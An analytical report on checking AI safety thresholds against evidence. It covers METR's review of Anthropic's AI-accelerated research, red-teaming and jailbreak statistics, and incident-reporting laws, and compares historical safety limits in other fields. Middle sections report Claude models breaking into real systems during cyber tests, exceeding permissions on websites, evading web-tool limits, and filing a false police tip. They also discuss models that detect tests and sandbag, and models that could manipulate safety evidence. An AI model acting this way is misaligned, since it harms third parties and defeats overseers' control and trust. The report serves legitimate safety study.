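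The definition also requires progress at double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI causes 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, so the actual rate is only about 1.6 times the rate without AI. Even at 2.8, the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives just over two. Cotra nevertheless reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable if "about twice" is close enough and progress is compared only with the past rate, but the policy also requires the comparison with the rate without AI.

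The strongest evidence may not be public. Anthropic used its right to redact what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders can therefore check the index calculation in broad terms, but they have to rely on METR's judgment that AI is the main cause. METR's conclusion is more credible than a claim from Anthropic alone, partly because METR had not expected a large acceleration.

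In early November, Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus for its planned public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met it, but that "this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, it stated in a second amendment to the prospectus that it had now met the threshold, based on its overall pace and "what we expect from future models", not on the performance of its existing models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes all three documents and points out that the last two can both be true, because the system card is about a single model and the second amendment is about where the company expects its research to go.

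The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. A company that waited for three more generations of data might prepare its safeguards too late. However, acting on a forecast makes the decision depend on forecasting skill, and METR could not publish the details of Anthropic's forecasts. The prospectus also complicates matters, because a company can face legal trouble for leaving out an important risk, but rapid progress also attracts investors.

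Anthropic's policy does not make clear what the determination commits the company to do. The company plans several measures for this threshold, including ambitious security research and comprehensive logging of its internal AI development. It also promises to delay development if it has clearly pulled ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. But the policy applies that promise, and a requirement for outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross the threshold. Anthropic has determined that its research as a whole meets the threshold but judges that its newest released model does not, a combination the policy does not clearly cover.

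Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own work, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and investment in the organization.

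AI was therefore writing most of the code at two companies, one of which appeared to have doubled its pace while the other had not sped up. Either the share of code is a poor guide to acceleration, or the two companies measure progress differently, or both. Google DeepMind's position also became less clear within weeks. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have been using the term more loosely than Anthropic does, or something may have changed since October. If the companies calculated and published the same index, outsiders could rule out at least some of these explanations.

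### Whether acceleration is dangerous

Even if everyone agreed that AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, that would not show that the doubling is dangerous, and there are no past cases to consult. The threshold is a warning about what may follow, so METR could conclude both that the July models might have crossed it and that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

Part of that warning is that other dangerous abilities will arrive before anyone is ready for them. Companies could test this by recording when a model first reaches an alert threshold, when one crosses the capability threshold, and when adequate safeguards are in place. If the time between the first two dates shrinks as progress speeds up, and the safeguards take as long as before, the claim gains support. OpenAI had less than four weeks between its first doubts about Astra's cyber abilities and strong evidence of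 them, but one case cannot show a trend. Faster progress would also affect routine assessments. At double speed, the six months that Anthropic allows between Risk Reports would contain a year of progress at the old rate, although its policy requires separate analyses of significantly more capable models in between.

The threshold also depends on the assumption that acceleration will compound. Cotra argues that if it does, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. The assumption will be testable by late 2027. If AECI is then rising at about four times its pre-October 2025 rate, acceleration is compounding. If it is still rising at about 1.9 times that rate, Anthropic's expectation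 of even greater acceleration will look wrong. A figure of 2.3 would be weak evidence either way, because it lies well within the uncertainty of the present estimate.

Predictions of catastrophe are harder to score. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a warning from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. As with biological attacks, a year without the predicted event would do little to show whether such a warning was right.

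Whether the danger grows also depends on whether safety work speeds up along with the rest of AI research. If AI also doubled the speed of safeguards research, companies might keep the same margin of safety in less time. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, which would have given some evidence on this. Anthropic dropped that check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

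Researchers could also test whether people can still oversee work that AI does at this speed, for example by planting errors in AI-written research and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers caught fewer as the volume of work grew, that would be direct evidence of one way acceleration could cause harm. But researchers would increasingly rely on AI to design these tests and analyze the results. Anthropic warns in its policy that once models reach this threshold, they may do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. Anthropic's models already help rate how much of the company's research they lead.

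## What red-team findings and incident records can confirm

Companies also learn about their models from red-teaming, in which people or programs look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and from records of things that have gone wrong. These sources are less orderly than trials, test networks and capability indexes, which researchers design to measure something in particular. Red-team findings and incident records can show that an assumption behind a threshold is false, but they are not much help in estimating how often a harm will occur, which also affects whether the threshold is in the right place.

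### Two jobs with one name

People use "red-teaming" for two kinds of test. In one, experts probe a model for dangerous capabilities, usually with its safeguards off, to find out whether it has crossed a threshold. In the other, testers attack a model's safeguards to find out whether they work.

Red-team findings about a model's capabilities are easily confused with findings about its safeguards. A model that refuses all dangerous questions may still be able to answer them, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends distinguishing what a model cannot do from what it refuses to do. If a jailbreak produces a confident but useless answer, the filter has failed, but the model may still lack the dangerous capability.

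The Forum regards expert probing as slower than automated benchmarks but better evidence of real-world risk, because experts can explore complicated scenarios. However, experts do not always agree on what they find. When biodefense specialists examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, Anthropic described their conclusions as mixed. Some noticed that the model knew more about certain aspects of weapons, while others were more struck by its critical errors. Both groups may have been right, so their findings do not settle whether the model's help was "significant".

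### What one finding proves

If one tester gets dangerous help from a protected model, that shows the safeguards can fail, even if many other testers failed to get any. But it doesn't show how often attackers would succeed. Red-teamers choose the attempts they think most likely to work, so their attempts are not a representative sample of what attackers would try, and often nobody counts the failed attempts.

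Published success rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat contrasts OpenAI's single-attempt figure of 6 percent for harmful text from its o1 model with rates of 78 and 89 percent against two other models when testers could keep trying. Those models are old and the tests were different, but persistence would matter in any such test. If each attempt has a 6 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

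In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute produced a rarer kind of finding, one that includes the total number of runs, so a rate can be calculated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. By a standard calculation, the true rate in that setting could be from about 11 to 35 percent.

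The setting matters as much as the number, because the institute had asked the model to attack something and had switched off its cyber safeguards. The same model might almost never do this when asked to sort invoices.

### When testers find nothing

How reassuring a failed search is depends on how good the search was. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that testers would discover the ability half the time if it were there. If they find nothing, the probability falls to

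(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.18

If testers would discover the ability 90 percent of the time and don't find it, the probability that the model has it falls to 4 percent. With a discovery rate of only 20 percent, the same result leaves the probability at 26 percent, hardly lower than before testing.

A search can fail because of weak elicitation, as with Anthropic's early tests that lacked basic techniques, or because testers have limited access. Anthropic found that US and UK government testers discovered weaknesses in its safeguards faster when they could see its classifiers' scores. Long collaboration also uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did. An outside team with a week and no inside information might therefore find nothing wrong with safeguards that would fail a longer test.

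Models may also recognize that they are being tested. A model could then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly to seem less capable. More tests of the same kind would not correct this, because the model would recognize them too.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations built by an outside partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of harm. Either the belief that it was in a simulation does not fully explain the model's behavior, or the edits did not convince it that the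 setting was real.

### Anthropic's automated red team

A comparison from October 2026 gives some idea of how much human testers can miss. Anthropic's bug bounties pay outsiders who find ways past its biological weapons classifiers. In an update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had compared an automated red-teaming system it built with the bounties it ran between April 20 and September 11.

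The system was tested on the same eight bounty questions with the same three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 combinations. It beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

The 24 contests are not independent, because each question appears three times. Still, if the system and its opponents were equally good, the system would win all eight questions less than half a percent of the time. Anthropic's original goal was for the system to do better than the whole crowd, which is harder to establish. Many people can find many different weaknesses, and beating the best entry on each question does not show that the system found them all. Anthropic judges that its system's findings were more substantial taken together, and plans to publish a fuller account.

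If the result holds up, a well-equipped attacker could do more than the bounties indicated. Anyone who judged the classifiers' strength by months of human effort would need to lower their estimate of it. The comparison does not show how often the classifiers fail in ordinary use, and it provides no evidence about whether the model behind them could help someone make a weapon.

Outsiders can learn even less from most bounties. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post, says that outsiders cannot see which submissions a company accepts or why, and that OpenAI's $25,000 biology bounty requires participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on experience at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers, and reports that companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is and do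 not promise to act on it. A published list of fixed weaknesses therefore leaves out failed attempts and findings that the company rejected.

### Who has to report an incident

Incidents avoid one weakness of red-teaming, since nobody staged them. Governments have begun to require reports of the most serious ones:

| Rules | What developers must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
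| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | "Serious incidents" | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Brookings describes the California deadlines correctly. Lawyers differ on who must report incidents under the law. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) writes that large frontier developers must, while ZwillGen writes that all frontier developers must. The legislature's summary of *SB 53* supports ZwillGen, because it refers to frontier developers in general when it describes incident reports. Only large developers have to send summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models to the state. Members of the public can also report incidents.

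Nearly everything on these lists is a harm that has already happened. The EU's serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and major disruption of critical infrastructure. California's include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. California also covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test meant to provoke it does not count. A model that ignores a restriction and does little damage would usually fall outside all these definitions.

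Researchers will not see most of the reports. California officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law exempts them from public records requests, according to Counsel Stack's copy. The Office of Emergency Services is to publish anonymized, aggregated information each year, starting in 2027. There are good reasons for the secrecy, including trade secrets and security, but a yearly total would do little to help check a threshold unless it also showed what the model could do and which safeguards were on.

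Singer and colleagues see SB 53 partly as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and write that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The law requires fairly little information in an incident report. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a report must include the date, the nature of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model.

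Companies publish other incidents voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a report on people who misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. The company tried to estimate the uplift in each case from the speed, scale and depth of the attack, but investigators had to guess what each attacker would have done without AI.

Public databases cover a wider range of incidents. The nonprofit-run AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor both rely mainly on news coverage. They hold many cases of common harms, such as fraud with faked voices and videos, but they cover events inside AI companies less well because journalists usually learn of those only when a company discloses them. Their totals can also rise just because journalists have become more interested in AI.

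### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a voluntary disclosure published on October 9, bears directly on the autonomy thresholds. It describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

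The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Fortune (2026), in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*, reports that on July 18 Anthropic had the model invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site, the model filled in a form to say it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it 81 days later, on October 7, when Anthropic told them.

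Anthropic classes most of the behavior in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. This behavior is relevant to the company's threshold for misaligned AI, which depends partly on a model's ability to act alone and deceptively. The report confirms that Claude sometimes exceeds its permissions on real systems, but it is much weaker evidence of deception. The police tip was false, but the model had been making up tasks to perform and may not have been trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic says that in the earlier break-ins Claude never tried to hide what it had done.

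The police case also shows a limit of capability thresholds. A small, year-old model was able to cause this incident because it had a task, a web connection and a form to submit. More capable models could do more damage with the same access, but a company that monitored only its most capable models would have missed this one.

Anthropic's report groups the incidents by type but does not give the number of tasks in which they could have occurred, so it provides no rate. The earlier break-ins show how hard it is to choose the right denominator. Anthropic found three of the four by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access during a cyber evaluation, a rate of one in 47,000. After discovering the fourth, it widened the search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds, which makes the rate about one in 120 million. In the AI Security Institute's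 runs with Mythos 5, unsanctioned actions occurred about one time in five. These figures differ so much mainly because Claude had little or no opportunity to break into anything in most of the 481 million transcripts.

The first search was also incomplete. It missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. The wider search found no other case as serious, but it relied on a first scan to select 9.2 million transcripts and on Claude to review them. If Claude tends to overlook misconduct that other Claude models commit, some cases could remain undiscovered.

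Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic switched off live web access for all its internal tests after the October findings. The precaution was sensible, but it will make the next set of figures harder to interpret. If such incidents become rarer, the reason may only be that the models have fewer opportunities.

### Three quiet years

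The catastrophes that most thresholds are meant to prevent have not happened, but this is very little evidence that the experts were too worried.

Take the two yearly risks of a large human-caused epidemic from the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey: 0.3 percent, and about 1.5 percent if AI gained certain abilities. To see whether events can decide between the two figures, compare how well each predicts a period without such an epidemic. If the yearly risk is 0.3 percent, the chance of three quiet years is 0.997³, or 99.1 percent. If it is 1.5 percent, the chance is 0.985³, or 95.6 percent. Both figures predict what has happened, and the lower one does so better by a ratio of only

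(0.997 / 0.985)³ ≈ 1.04

Somebody who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a 51 percent chance. Ten quiet years would favor it by 1.13 to 1. To favor it by 20 to 1, which is still not overwhelming, would take about 247 years:

ln 20 / ln(0.997 / 0.985) ≈ 247

The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, but new models appear every few months, and nobody will have 247 years of experience with the models of 2026.

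Three years without an incident are even weaker evidence when there is no competing estimate to compare against. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, they rule out only a yearly risk above 63 percent.

A single epidemic of this kind would favor the higher figure by 5 to 1, enough to offset the evidence from about 133 years without one. Investigators would still have to find out whether AI had helped, and the evidence would come too late for the people the threshold was supposed to protect.

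### How safeguards hide the signal

The calculation so far leaves out the safeguards that companies already have in place. If nobody has used a model for a biological attack, that may be because the model is harmless, because it is dangerous but the safeguards are working, or because few people are trying.

As safeguards become more effective, the absence of attacks provides less evidence about whether they were necessary. Suppose an unprotected model would raise the yearly risk of an attack from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, but safeguards prevent 90 percent of the increase. The actual risk is then 0.42 percent. It would take almost 2,500 years without an attack to distinguish this model from a harmless one at odds of 20 to 1, compared with 247 years if the model were unprotected.

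A company that sees no incidents may therefore wrongly conclude that its model is harmless and remove protections that were keeping people safe, or wrongly credit its protections and keep filters that block only legitimate research. Visible safeguards can also discourage people from attempting misuse, in which case even a record of attempts will show few and look reassuring.

Red-teaming helps a little in explaining why attacks haven't occurred. If testers can easily get past the safeguards and still no attacks follow, the safeguards are less likely to be the main reason. But attackers may lack the testers' skill or not know that the safeguards are weak.

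### Counting attempts and near misses

Companies can count the attempts that their safeguards block. These are much more common than successful attacks, and they give some evidence of how many people try to misuse a model, which no laboratory trial can measure. The raw count is hard to interpret because it includes students, curious users, researchers and hired red-teamers, and may include hundreds of attempts by one determined person. A blocked request also doesn't show whether the person would have gone on to build anything.

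The count also leaves out every attempt that the safeguards missed. A company with two separate detectors can estimate that number the way ecologists estimate fish populations. Suppose real-time filters catch 80 serious attempts, later monitoring catches 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The filters caught 40 of the 50 that monitoring caught, or 80 percent. If they also caught 80 percent of all attempts, there were about 100, and 10 escaped both detectors. This works only if the detectors' misses are unrelated. In practice, a well-disguised request is likely to get past both, so the true number of missed attempts would be higher.

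For autonomy, the equivalent is a model's attempt to leave its test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks such an attempt before the model can act, ends the task and alerts a person. Each alert is a near miss that Anthropic can count and investigate, much as nuclear regulators have long studied accident precursors. The company also searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found models exploiting mistakes in the setup of their test environments, though none of these cases led to a break-in elsewhere.

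Near misses can greatly speed up learning, but only if we know how they relate to catastrophes. Suppose there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. A yearly catastrophe risk of 0.3 percent would then mean about 3 near misses a year, and a risk of 1.5 percent would mean about 15. A year with 4 near misses would favor the lower figure by about 260 to 1. It would take about 460 years without a catastrophe to favor it as strongly.

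But if there are only 200 near misses for every catastrophe, the two risk figures would imply 0.6 and 3 near misses a year, and the same 4 near misses would favor the *higher* figure by about 57 to 1. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and it would probably change whenever companies changed their models or safeguards. For now, near misses are more useful for learning how things go wrong than for estimating the yearly risk.

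### Models without the same protection

A third approach is to look at models without strong safeguards, such as open models. If one of them had the ability a threshold describes and no harm followed, its developer's safeguards could not explain the lack of harm.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies that copy a leading model's abilities by collecting its answers on a large scale, then release near-frontier models without comparably strong safeguards. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu copied the cyber abilities of leading US models. Anthropic competes with these companies and says its own models have been copied this way, so it has an interest in stressing the danger.

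The comparison is still difficult. The open models are usually somewhat less capable, so a lack of attacks may only mean that they have not reached the threshold. Their developers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, so blocked attempts and most near misses go uncounted. For biological weapons, researchers might again wait centuries for an attack, even if the models were dangerous.

The method is more useful for cybercrime because cybercrime is common. Investigators could record which model attackers used and check whether attacks of a given kind increase soon after an open model becomes able to carry them out. They would also need to track the total number of attacks, since some attackers will only have switched from a protected model to an open one.

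## How other fields revised limits first set by judgment

Scientists and regulators in other fields have also set safety limits before anyone could measure the danger. Some of those limits are now decades old, so we can see what changed them, how long that took, and whether the first guess was too strict or too lenient.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join genes from different species and insert them into bacteria, which then copied them. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, and some scientists feared accidentally creating a strain that caused epidemics or cancer. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. It acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated the risk.

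About 150 scientists met the following February at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They agreed to end the pause and to match each kind of experiment with one of four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to isolated rooms with airlocks. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* says that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so protection should be greater at the beginning, and the levels should later be raised or lowered with experience.

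*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the conference participants chose containment levels. One working group imagined what could go wrong, sorted experiments into three main classes of hazard, and "arbitrarily applied" a complicated hierarchy of containment to them. On the last day, after the lunch bell had rung, the chairman called for a show of hands on the draft statement, and four or five people voted against it.

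Later that year, Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research. An NIH committee spent 1975 turning the statement into detailed rules. In December it succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure", as Fredrickson put it in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The guidelines came out in June 1976 and defined four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. The strictest physical level required airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through glove ports. Biological containment relied on bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory.

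The people who set these levels knew a great deal about genes but much less about infection. At Asilomar, a British specialist in epidemics asked one panel's members whether they had worked with organisms that could cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little experience. The same specialist and a colleague had presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass its new genes to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb such evidence. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed old and new data on the strain and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Some of the evidence for relaxing the limits had therefore been available when scientists first proposed them. The virologists who overestimated beginners in the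 Active Site survey made a similar mistake, because their expertise also covered only part of the question.

The NIH also planned a direct test. Two of its scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, proposed putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in rodents, into K-12 and exposing animals to the bacteria. If even these bacteria did little harm, ordinary experiments would look much safer. In the spring of 1977, Time's *Doomsday* reported that "worst case" experiments with animal tumor viruses would begin that summer in a new maximum-containment laboratory. Opponents sued in May to block the polyoma study, and the court did not rule for the government until March 1978.

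The team published its results in *Science* in 1979. Mice given the live bacteria generally did not become infected. Some purified preparations of the recombinant DNA could infect animals when injected, but much less readily than the virus itself.

Critics objected to how the tests were designed and reported. An article in Grist quotes a planning meeting at which one participant said that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but would go "politically in the wrong direction". It also says that even the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumors and that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. The charge of suppression is doubtful, since *Science* published the team's tests in both mice and hamsters. The objection to the design is stronger, because testing a weakened strain gives little information about a hardier one.

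The polyoma experiments had less influence on the first revision than their fame suggests. The NIH issued its relaxed guidelines in December 1978, after the Falmouth consensus but before the polyoma papers appeared. Talbot, an NIH official, writes that risk experiments provided "part" of the scientific support for the changes made over time. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* gives another reason for easing the rules on *E. coli*: no experiment with it had caused harm.

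Fredrickson thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, but revising them took thirty. The NIH had promised frequent revisions without setting a procedure, so opponents could attack the process as well as the science. In July 1978 the NIH published a 136-page package with its proposal, mailed it to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses. The new version included a procedure for further changes, and after that the NIH revised the guidelines about every three months.

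*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the main steps. In January 1980, the NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with the K-12 strain, which about 80 percent of all studies used. In July 1981, it exempted research with that strain. In February 1982, its advisory committee considered making the guidelines voluntary but voted 17 to 3 for a proposal that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

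In a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, a former member of the advisory committee, estimates that the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most. He considers the caution reasonable despite the delay, since nobody had a firm basis for estimating the harm. Fredrickson adds that the restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", because an experiment that could show whether a type of work was dangerous was itself subject to the rules for dangerous work.

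By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had made millions of copies of recombinant DNA, called clones, without any demonstrated hazard. If one million of these were independent trials, and people would have noticed any harm, the risk per clone would probably be below 3 in a million. This record is far more informative than a few years without a biological attack, because each clone was a separate chance for harm. But much of the early work took place under containment, so the record partly reflects the safeguards.

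### Nuclear reactors

US regulators originally judged a nuclear reactor by whether it could withstand the accidents that engineers considered credible, such as a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. They did not estimate how often serious accidents would happen. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was the first thorough attempt to estimate this.

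Rasmussen's team examined two plants. For each, they listed the events that could start an accident, traced which safety systems would then have to fail, and multiplied the probabilities along each path. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. They also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that regulators had focused on.

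In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the study's method but not of the confidence placed in its results. The group could not tell whether the risk estimate was too high or too low, but it was sure the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. It also criticized the study's summary, which compared the danger from reactors to that from meteorites. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable.

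Two months later, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. In September 1977, a valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there had also cut back the cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they discovered the problem in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had warned his colleagues about the mistake, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

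The event at Davis-Besse was an accident precursor, meaning an event that could have led to a disaster if more had gone wrong. The Lewis group had already recommended analyzing such events, and in 1979 the NRC began a program to do so. Its analysts take whatever failed in the real event as given, and then calculate the chance that the remaining safety systems would have failed too. If an event disables one of two pumps, for example, the analysts ask how likely the second pump was to fail while the plant needed it. They can then combine many events into a rough accident rate:

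accident rate ≈ sum of the chances that each precursor would have become an accident / years of reactor operation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 reactor-years produced 100 precursors, two with a 10 percent chance each of becoming an accident and 98 with a 0.1 percent chance each. These probabilities add up to 0.298 expected accidents, or about one per 1,340 reactor-years, even if no accident has happened. The two most dangerous events account for two thirds of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on how well the analysts understood them.

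The program's first report, which Minarick and Kukielka published in 1982, covered about 430 reactor-years from 1969 to 1979. They went through about 19,400 event reports and identified 169 precursors. They estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the rate of core melting in Rasmussen's study. The two studies defined the accident slightly differently, and the nuclear industry's safety institute reviewed the events and arrived at a much lower figure.

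Three Mile Island counts against the 1975 estimate. If core melts occurred once in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one during 430 reactor-years would be about 2 percent. But the accident does not independently confirm the precursor estimate, because Minarick and Kukielka had included it among the events they used.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency procedures, and in 1986 it adopted general goals for acceptable risk. It published the full reassessment, *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), in December 1990, covering five plants, including both of those studied in 1975. Critics had objected to how an earlier draft used expert opinion, so for the final version the experts were trained in estimating probabilities and their reasoning was recorded.

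For Surry, one of the two original plants, the average estimate was about 4 cases of core damage per 100,000 reactor-years, leaving out fires and earthquakes. That is close to Rasmussen's figure, but the plants and their crews had changed since 1975, so the match doesn't show that he was right then. The top of the 90 percent range was still about 19 times the bottom.

Precursor analysis continued to identify problems after the reassessment. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a 0.6 percent chance of core damage. A plant could run for many years at that level of risk without an accident, so its accident record would not have revealed the danger.

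### Lead in children's blood

In the 1960s, American doctors generally worried about a child's blood lead only above 60 micrograms per deciliter, roughly the level at which they saw symptoms of poisoning. Public health officials lowered the level of concern to 40 around 1970, and the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) lowered it to 30 in 1975, 25 in 1985 and 10 in 1991. In 2012 the CDC replaced the level of concern with a reference value of 5, which it reduced to 3.5 in 2021.

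The change came from studying children who seemed healthy. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues compared schoolchildren with high and low levels of lead in their baby teeth. None had been diagnosed with lead poisoning, but those with more lead scored about four points lower on an IQ test. This comparison alone could not show that lead caused the difference, because families exposed to more lead also tended to be poorer. Researchers in several countries therefore followed children from birth, repeatedly measuring the lead in their blood and adjusting for income, the mother's IQ and the home environment.

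In 2005, Lanphear and colleagues combined data on 1,333 children from seven of these studies. They estimated that IQ fell by 3.9 points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms, by another 1.9 points from 10 to 20, and by 1.1 from 20 to 30. Each microgram therefore did the most damage below 10, the range that counted as safe under the CDC's limit at the time.

The timing also depended partly on what officials could detect and manage. National surveys found that 88 percent of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood between 1976 and 1980. A limit of 10 would have classed nearly all children that age as cases, and officials would have had no realistic way to follow them up. By 1988–1991, after companies had removed most of the lead from gasoline and food cans, the share had fallen to 9 percent. The cheap screening test of the 1980s also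 worked poorly below about 25 micrograms, the limit the CDC set in 1985.

Researchers had found no level of lead without harm, so in 2012 the CDC set its reference value at the level that the most exposed 2.5 percent of young children exceeded. The value therefore falls whenever children's exposure falls, even if nobody learns anything new about lead. An AI threshold also changes with its surroundings when a company compares its model with whatever else is available, but the change in the lead value leads to more protection.

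### Computers for export

During the Cold War and afterwards, the United States restricted exports of powerful computers because other countries could use them to design weapons or break codes. Officials measured computing power in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). In January 1996, an exporter needed a license to sell a machine above 2,000 Mtops to a military buyer in countries such as China and Russia, or above 7,000 Mtops to a civilian one. By early 2002, the limit for both was 190,000 Mtops. The limit for military buyers had doubled about every eleven months on average.

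The reasoning behind the 1996 limits came partly from *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for the government by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart. They argued that a sensible limit has to lie between two levels of performance. The lower is that of the best computers a government cannot realistically control, because many companies sell them or buyers can easily assemble them. The upper is the level that important military uses require. If ordinary machines become good enough for those uses, the lower level passes the upper one and no limit makes sense.

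The lower point was much easier to estimate, and it rose with every new generation of processors. In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found little evidence for the claim that machines at the 1996 limits were uncontrollable. It also found that officials had not properly assessed how countries of concern might use them. It similarly criticized the 2002 increase, saying the government had not adequately analyzed the military uses of computers that would no longer need a license.

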